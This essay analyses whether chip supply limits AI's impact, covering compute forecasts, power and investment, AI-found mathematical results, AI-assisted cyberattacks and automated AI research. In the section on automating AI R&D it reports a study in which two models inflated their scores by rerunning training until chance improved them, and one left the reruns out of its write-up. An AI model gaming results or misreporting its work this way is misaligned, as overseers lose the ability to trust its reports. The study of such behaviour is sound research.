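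Improvements to models reduce the number of chips needed for a given task. The price of a given level of performance is falling much faster than the number of chips is growing, so a smaller model will probably be able to do a given kind of office work soon after the first model can. The supply of chips could therefore delay broad automation by a few years after AI becomes capable of it, but is unlikely to delay it by decades unless growth in chip production stops.

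### The forecast of a shortage

Epoch AI warned in May that a "compute crunch" was probably near, because demand seemed to be growing about tenfold a year and capacity only 3.4-fold. The time until demand catches up is

years = log(capacity ÷ demand) ÷ log(demand growth ÷ capacity growth)

Its highest estimate of potential demand from software engineers was 4 billion output tokens a second, a fifth of the capacity for short prompts. From that level, demand would catch up with capacity in about 1.5 years. The table shows how much this time depends on the growth rates. The 4.5-fold rate is roughly how fast Google's token totals have grown recently.

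| Growth in capacity | Demand grows 10× a year | Demand grows 4.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6× a year | 1.2 years | 2.9 years |
| 3.4× a year | 1.5 years | 5.7 years |
| 4.6× a year | 2.1 years | Never |

The starting point is even less certain. The 4 billion figure for demand assumes prompts of 25,000 tokens. Capacity for prompts of that length was 6 billion, so demand would catch up in less than five months at the original growth rates. But the 4 billion figure also assumes that every engineer who uses AI daily uses as much as some Apple engineers are allowed to. Starting from the low estimate of 0.2 billion, demand would take more than three years to catch up.

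Actual use at the time was far below the limit. Models worldwide processed about 5 billion tokens of all types a second. If they processed eight input tokens for each output token, about 0.6 billion of those were output, or 3 per cent of the capacity for short prompts. Epoch AI concluded that the Blackwell chips could have served all the world's traffic with a model as large as Kimi K2.6, provided the prompts were not too long.

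In a shortage, suppliers would raise the price of the largest models, and customers with less valuable work would move to smaller ones. The forecast is therefore about the price of the best models for long tasks, and it could come true even while the total number of tokens kept growing.

### Signs of scarcity in 2026

Chips were already scarce when the forecast appeared. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported in May that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30 per cent that year. Anthropic had reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours and offered incentives to use its models at other times. It had also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, which may have been well above the usual price.

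Other evidence since May is limited, but like Anthropic's unmet demand, it suggests that supply is short. In an overview updated on 18 November, Epoch AI describes demand for AI chips as still exceeding supply. WEKA, which sells storage for AI data centres and so has a commercial interest, reported the same month that buyers were running into limits on power, memory and rack space.

None of this amounts to the general shortage in the forecast. Anthropic's newer models cost customers less per task than the ones they replaced, which would be surprising if inference were becoming scarcer everywhere. The company's high profit on each request suggests that scarcity has instead let it keep prices well above its costs. Chip rental prices for the second half of 2026 would test the forecast better than any supplier's account of its own demand.

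One company can run short of computing while the world has capacity to spare, because the leading AI developers use less of the world's computing than one might expect from their prominence. The table gives Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025.

| Developer | Computing used (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
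| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then, but data centres take time to install new chips, and perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. The five developers used about 38 to 51 per cent of those running. OpenAI and Anthropic alone used 15 to 20 per cent, according to Epoch AI.

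Both companies can grow faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share of the world's computing. If they quadruple their computing each year while the world total triples, their share will double in about two and a half years. They may take it partly from companies that would have used the chips for other things, in which case there would be more AI agents even if no more chips were made.

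### Memory, factories, electricity and money

Long agent sessions depend most on how fast chips can read from memory. The chips that the five largest designers had shipped could together read 68 to 75 million terabytes a second, and Epoch AI finds that this total has grown 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year. The 48,000 Blackwell racks would account for about 28 million terabytes a second. Some of the shipped chips were still waiting to be installed, and others may never run.

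Factories can still increase output quickly. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom, which makes Google's TPU chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in its third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second. The number of chips rose by about 65 per cent, and the rest of the gain came from a more powerful design. American imports of large computers, most of them for AI, have also grown, from a yearly rate of $200 billion a year ago to more than $500 billion, according to Understanding AI. But the most advanced chips come mainly from one company, TSMC in Taiwan.

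Electricity would seriously constrain the largest projections. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. The Blackwell racks come to about 8 million H100-equivalents, and producing 46 billion tokens a second with 25,000-token prompts would take nearly eight times as many. At OpenAI's ratio, that larger number would need almost 70 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts AI's present use at tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York state's.

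Newer chips should need less power. Nvidia claims that a GB300 system can run up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as an H200 system, though this is the seller's best case on one model. Even a fivefold improvement over OpenAI's 2025 mix of chips would cut the power requirement to about 14 gigawatts.

Spending may become the tightest limit. New computing power grows roughly as fast as spending multiplied by computing power per dollar. Epoch AI finds that a dollar has bought about 49 per cent more chip performance each year since 2023. The largest cloud companies had been increasing their investment by about 70 per cent a year. Together, these rates imply that the computing power added each year grows by a factor of about 2.5 (1.7 × 1.49), which matches the trend in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

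Investment has since sped up. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 118 per cent more than a year earlier. If computing per dollar kept improving at the same rate, additions to computing capacity would grow about 3.2-fold a year, although some of the extra money is going to higher memory prices. All of these companies except Microsoft now invest more than their operations bring in, so they must borrow or sell shares to keep this up, and analysts expect the five to spend well over $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI calculates that once OpenAI and Anthropic can no longer grow by taking computing from others, fourfold yearly growth would require the industry's investment to more than double every year from about that level. Investors could sustain this only if AI had already begun to make the whole economy grow much faster.

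## When a small amount of inference has large effects

A shortage of chips would do little to limit uses of AI that need few tokens. AI agents in a call centre need about twice as much inference to answer twice as many calls, so their effect grows with volume. But once someone has found a mathematical proof, everyone can use it without running more inference, which makes it what economists call a nonrival good. The amount of inference is also a poor guide to the size of the effect when one person can affect many others, as a criminal can by breaking into the computers of people who never chose to use AI. If uses like these matter most, society could change long before the world runs enough inference to do half of its office work.

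### Mathematics

By August 2026 an early version of OpenAI's Astra model had solved ten problems whose main question mathematicians had made no progress on for at least a decade. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the total cost of the tokens at roughly $2,000 at the prices of its GPT-5.6 Sol model. Sol's output tokens cost $30 per million, so the solutions took at most about 67 million output tokens. By the rough estimate given earlier, the world's models were producing 0.6 billion output tokens a second that spring, or 67 million in about a ninth of a second.

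At the rates from METR's tasks, 67 million tokens equal 8 to 83 days of one person's work. Nobody expected a mathematician to solve ten such problems in 83 days, so counting worker-equivalents badly understates the value of these tokens.

The $2,000 does not include the cost of failed attempts. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (thezvi) quotes OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying that the company had tried other major problems without success but had not spent much on each. OpenAI did disclose the number of attempts for a larger release in October. It gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and the model solved or made progress on 372 (thezvi, *New Math from OpenAI*, 2026). The average solution took as much computing as three hours of reasoning with OpenAI's public models, according to *OpenAI claims to have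 solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

If the failed attempts also took three hours each, the whole project used 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours per success. Five hundred agents could do that in a day. By Epoch AI's lowest estimate, the chips shipped from 2025 to 2027 could run 33 million agents at once. The failures may have run for longer. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes that OpenAI did not release times for individual problems. Even if the project had used a hundred times as much computing, less than 0.2 per cent of those chips could have done it in a day.

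The hardest problems cost more. The model worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI says it spent millions of dollars on computing for the Millennium Prize problems, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, $1 million buys 20 billion output tokens, which is only about half a minute of the world's token output.

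All these figures leave out training, which takes far more computing. Customers pay for part of it, and investors pay for the rest because they expect more customers. A company that could sell little inference might never have been able to build the model. The amount of deployment therefore affects how soon such an ability appears, even if using it takes very little computing.

People have already copied and extended some of the results. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture about distances between points. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reported that within a week, human researchers had adapted the model's technique to disprove another major conjecture. OpenAI lists five later papers that build on the May result, including one on how long a computer needs to find the two points in a set that are furthest apart.

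Mathematics may be the first field AI has changed throughout. By late November 2026, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed contributions from AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). This comes close to meeting Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's definition of "narrowly transformative" AI, which requires a practically irreversible change in one field.

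The October results have had little effect outside mathematics so far. One of them is a faster way to multiply matrices (tables of numbers), which is most of what AI chips do. With the new method, doubling the size of the matrices multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the method taught in schools. A practical version could make all AI cheaper. But thezvi reports that nobody has yet found a case where it is faster in practice, because its advantage appears only with large enough matrices.

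Understanding the results also takes people's time. Many of the papers are over 100 pages long. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. The blog post *Slopocalypse* objects that mathematicians want new understanding, and that solving problems is only a proxy for it. A computer-checked proof is correct even if no one understands it, but people may need to understand it before they can apply its ideas elsewhere.

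### Cyberattacks

An employer who delegates work to AI has to check the results and pay for the failures. A criminal can skip most of the checking, and a failed attack costs little. An attack is worth attempting when

chance of success × gain > cost of the attempt

Suppose a successful attack brings in $20,000. If each attempt takes $400 worth of a person's time, at least 2 per cent of attempts must succeed for the attacker to break even. If AI cuts the cost of an attempt to $4, one success in 5,000 is enough. Small organisations that were not worth a criminal's time then become worth attacking, even if the AI is no better at attacking than a person.

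This fits what Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026. The agency described "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). It said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind.

In Japan, the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, more than seven times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month (Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*, 2026). Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the regulator doesn't count those separately, and one successful attack on a shared supplier can lead to many reports. Neither country's figures measure the damage in money, so we can't yet compare these attacks with AI's effect on output.

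AI can also find weaknesses in the methods that protect data. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens to find cryptographic weaknesses with Claude Mythos Preview. Many software engineers each cost more than that per year, but a weakness in a widely used method affects everyone who relies on it.

Defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses, but a fix protects only the organisations that install it, and some take a long time to do so. The British agency said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. Slow adoption therefore increases the harm from attacks as well as delaying AI's benefits. More chips would make little difference to attackers who already have all the inference they need.

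### AI that does AI research

Improvements to AI can also be copied. A more efficient way to train or run models improves every copy that uses it, so a small amount of inference spent on AI research could raise the value of all other inference. The argument that this would change society quickly depends on three premises: AI can do the research, many AI researchers working at once would produce much faster progress, and that progress would spread to the rest of the economy.

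Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's chips could run about 7 million worker-equivalents in 2025, and that the leading AI companies together employed on the order of 10,000 people, not all of them researchers. If AI could have done those people's jobs, about 0.14 per cent of OpenAI's inference would have matched their combined workforce.

The best-known forecast of this kind is AI 2027, published in April 2025. Its compute forecast includes these figures for the leading company:

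| Quarter of 2027 | AI researchers running | Level of AI | Speed of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 300,000 | Superhuman coder | 4× |
| Second | 400,000 | Superhuman coder | 10× |
| Third | 500,000 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50× |
| Fourth | 600,000 | Superintelligence | 2,000× |

AI 2027 expects the company to use only 6 per cent of its computing to run these AI researchers and 35 per cent for their experiments. Using more to run them would leave too little to test their ideas. So even in this forecast the company needs a lot of computing, though only a small part of it is for inference by the researchers.

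The forecast has been about right on chips so far. It predicted 18 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated that manufacturers had sold about 20 million. But it described its figures for how companies would divide their computing as a best guess, and an accurate forecast of chip sales is not evidence that AI can do research.

### Can AI do the research?

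AI already does much of the programming in AI research. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, May 2026) argued that this amounts to automating a major part of the research, since most people Clark meets at the leading companies now write code entirely through AI. OpenAI said the share of its research computing used for coding inference grew 100-fold in the six months before July 2026 (quoted by thezvi in *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*). That share may have started near zero, and OpenAI added that such figures do not measure research progress.

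Epoch AI has tested whether AI can make a discovery by itself. It gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 and asked them to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch compared their work with a recent human invention, a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had internet access or had seen the paper that introduced this method.

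On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. Over equal training time, it achieved 15 per cent. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol did not mention its reruns in its write-up.

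Newer models did better, but they had probably learned about the human method in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement it but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither fully matched the original, so the models have difficulty implementing ideas as well as having them.

The test covers one invention and used 3,000 GPU-hours, which is very little for an AI company. If the GPUs were about as fast as H100s, OpenAI could have supplied that in about six seconds with all the computing it had at the end of 2025, and could run more than 130 such projects a day with 1 per cent of it. A low success rate might then be good enough, as it was for the 4,000 mathematical problems. But people would have to find the real discoveries among more than 130 reports a day, many of them misleading, whereas a computer can check a proof.

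Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on research that has no fixed score to improve. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers and gave them to agents running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The original authors then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

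The agents mostly lacked judgement. They proposed promising ideas, then dropped them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half their budget. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. GPT-5.6 Sol, working with different supporting software, failed in much the same ways on one of the questions.

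Two papers are a very small sample, the reviewers knew that AI had done the work, and stronger models have come out since. Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who also worked on the study, wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. They acknowledge that their known views could have influenced the study, and they published the reviews so that others can judge.

Agents do much better when the goal is easy to measure. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which agents beat the human baseline at making a small language model train faster. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), accept that AI will bring rapid gains in efficiency but doubt that these will lead to explosive progress. They may be conceding more than they intend, because greater efficiency would let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. The first premise is therefore false at present for research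 as a whole, but partly true for the kind of research that could speed up further AI research.

### Do more researchers mean faster progress?

If AI could do all of a company's AI research, each improvement in efficiency would let the company run more AI researchers to look for the next one. But each improvement would also be harder to find than the last. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that the first effect is probably stronger, because AI software has probably been improving faster than the research effort behind it has grown.

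Suppose that a company's total research effort to date has to rise by 41 per cent to double efficiency, and that each doubling gives the company twice as many researchers. Each doubling then takes about 71 per cent as long as the one before (1.41 ÷ 2). If the first takes 12 months, the second takes 8.5 and the third takes 6. If this pattern continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. But if total effort has to quadruple each time, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and progress slows down.

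Since nothing can double infinitely often in 41 months, some limit must apply. The economist Phil Trammell thinks that one of them is how far researchers can divide up the work. Two identical factories make twice as many goods, but two teams that write the same paper have produced only one idea. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, proposes that

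useful research effort = the smaller of the effort available and the effort that can run in parallel

Trammell gives the example of trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could double it in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test one improvement before starting the next. AI research has similar constraints. Calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, and a million AI researchers have to avoid repeating each other's work and learn from each other's results.

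The outcome then depends on how fast the limit rises. If it rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, progress explodes as in the simple calculation. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than technology as a whole, the explosion still comes, but later. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Nobody has measured which case applies. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, think the data behind this debate is less reliable than most people realise, and want experiments to replace it.

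A related formula, Amdahl's law, covers steps that AI cannot speed up at all. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

If half the work becomes 100 times as fast, the whole gets done only about twice as fast, and if 90 per cent does, about 9 times as fast. To reach AI 2027's figure of 2,000, the steps that don't speed up could take no more than 0.05 per cent of the original time, or under four and a half hours in a year, which is less than the wait for a single large training run.

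Better AI researchers might avoid some of these steps by choosing more promising experiments or learning as much from smaller ones. Trammell accepts that AI researchers will become more numerous and more capable, and that they should be easier to coordinate than people because they can start with the same knowledge and share every result. He still expects automated research to speed up innovation greatly. His objection applies most strongly to forecasts that simply multiply the number of researchers, and it makes a 4-fold speed-up much more plausible than a 2,000-fold one.

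### From better AI to a changed society

Most of the economy would take time to change even after a much better model arrived. If AI designed a promising drug in an afternoon, doctors would still need years to test it on patients. Firms would still need factories to make robots, and they would still have to reorganise their work. A far more capable AI could help with all of this, but it could not remove the wait in a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

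Effects avoid these delays when they need no new equipment and no one else's cooperation. Cyberattacks are the clearest example, because the victims do not have to adopt anything. Mathematicians can use a new result right away, but turning it into a product still takes time. Improvements to existing AI services also spread quickly. If a company finds a way to halve the cost of running its models, more than a billion people could be using the cheaper version within weeks, although their employers may take years to make full use of it.

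AI research may also avoid the delays, at least until it needs more chips. A company that develops a better research agent can use it first, without having to find a customer or persuade another firm to reorganise. If AI research began to accelerate itself, it could advance a great deal inside a few companies before productivity or employment figures showed any change.
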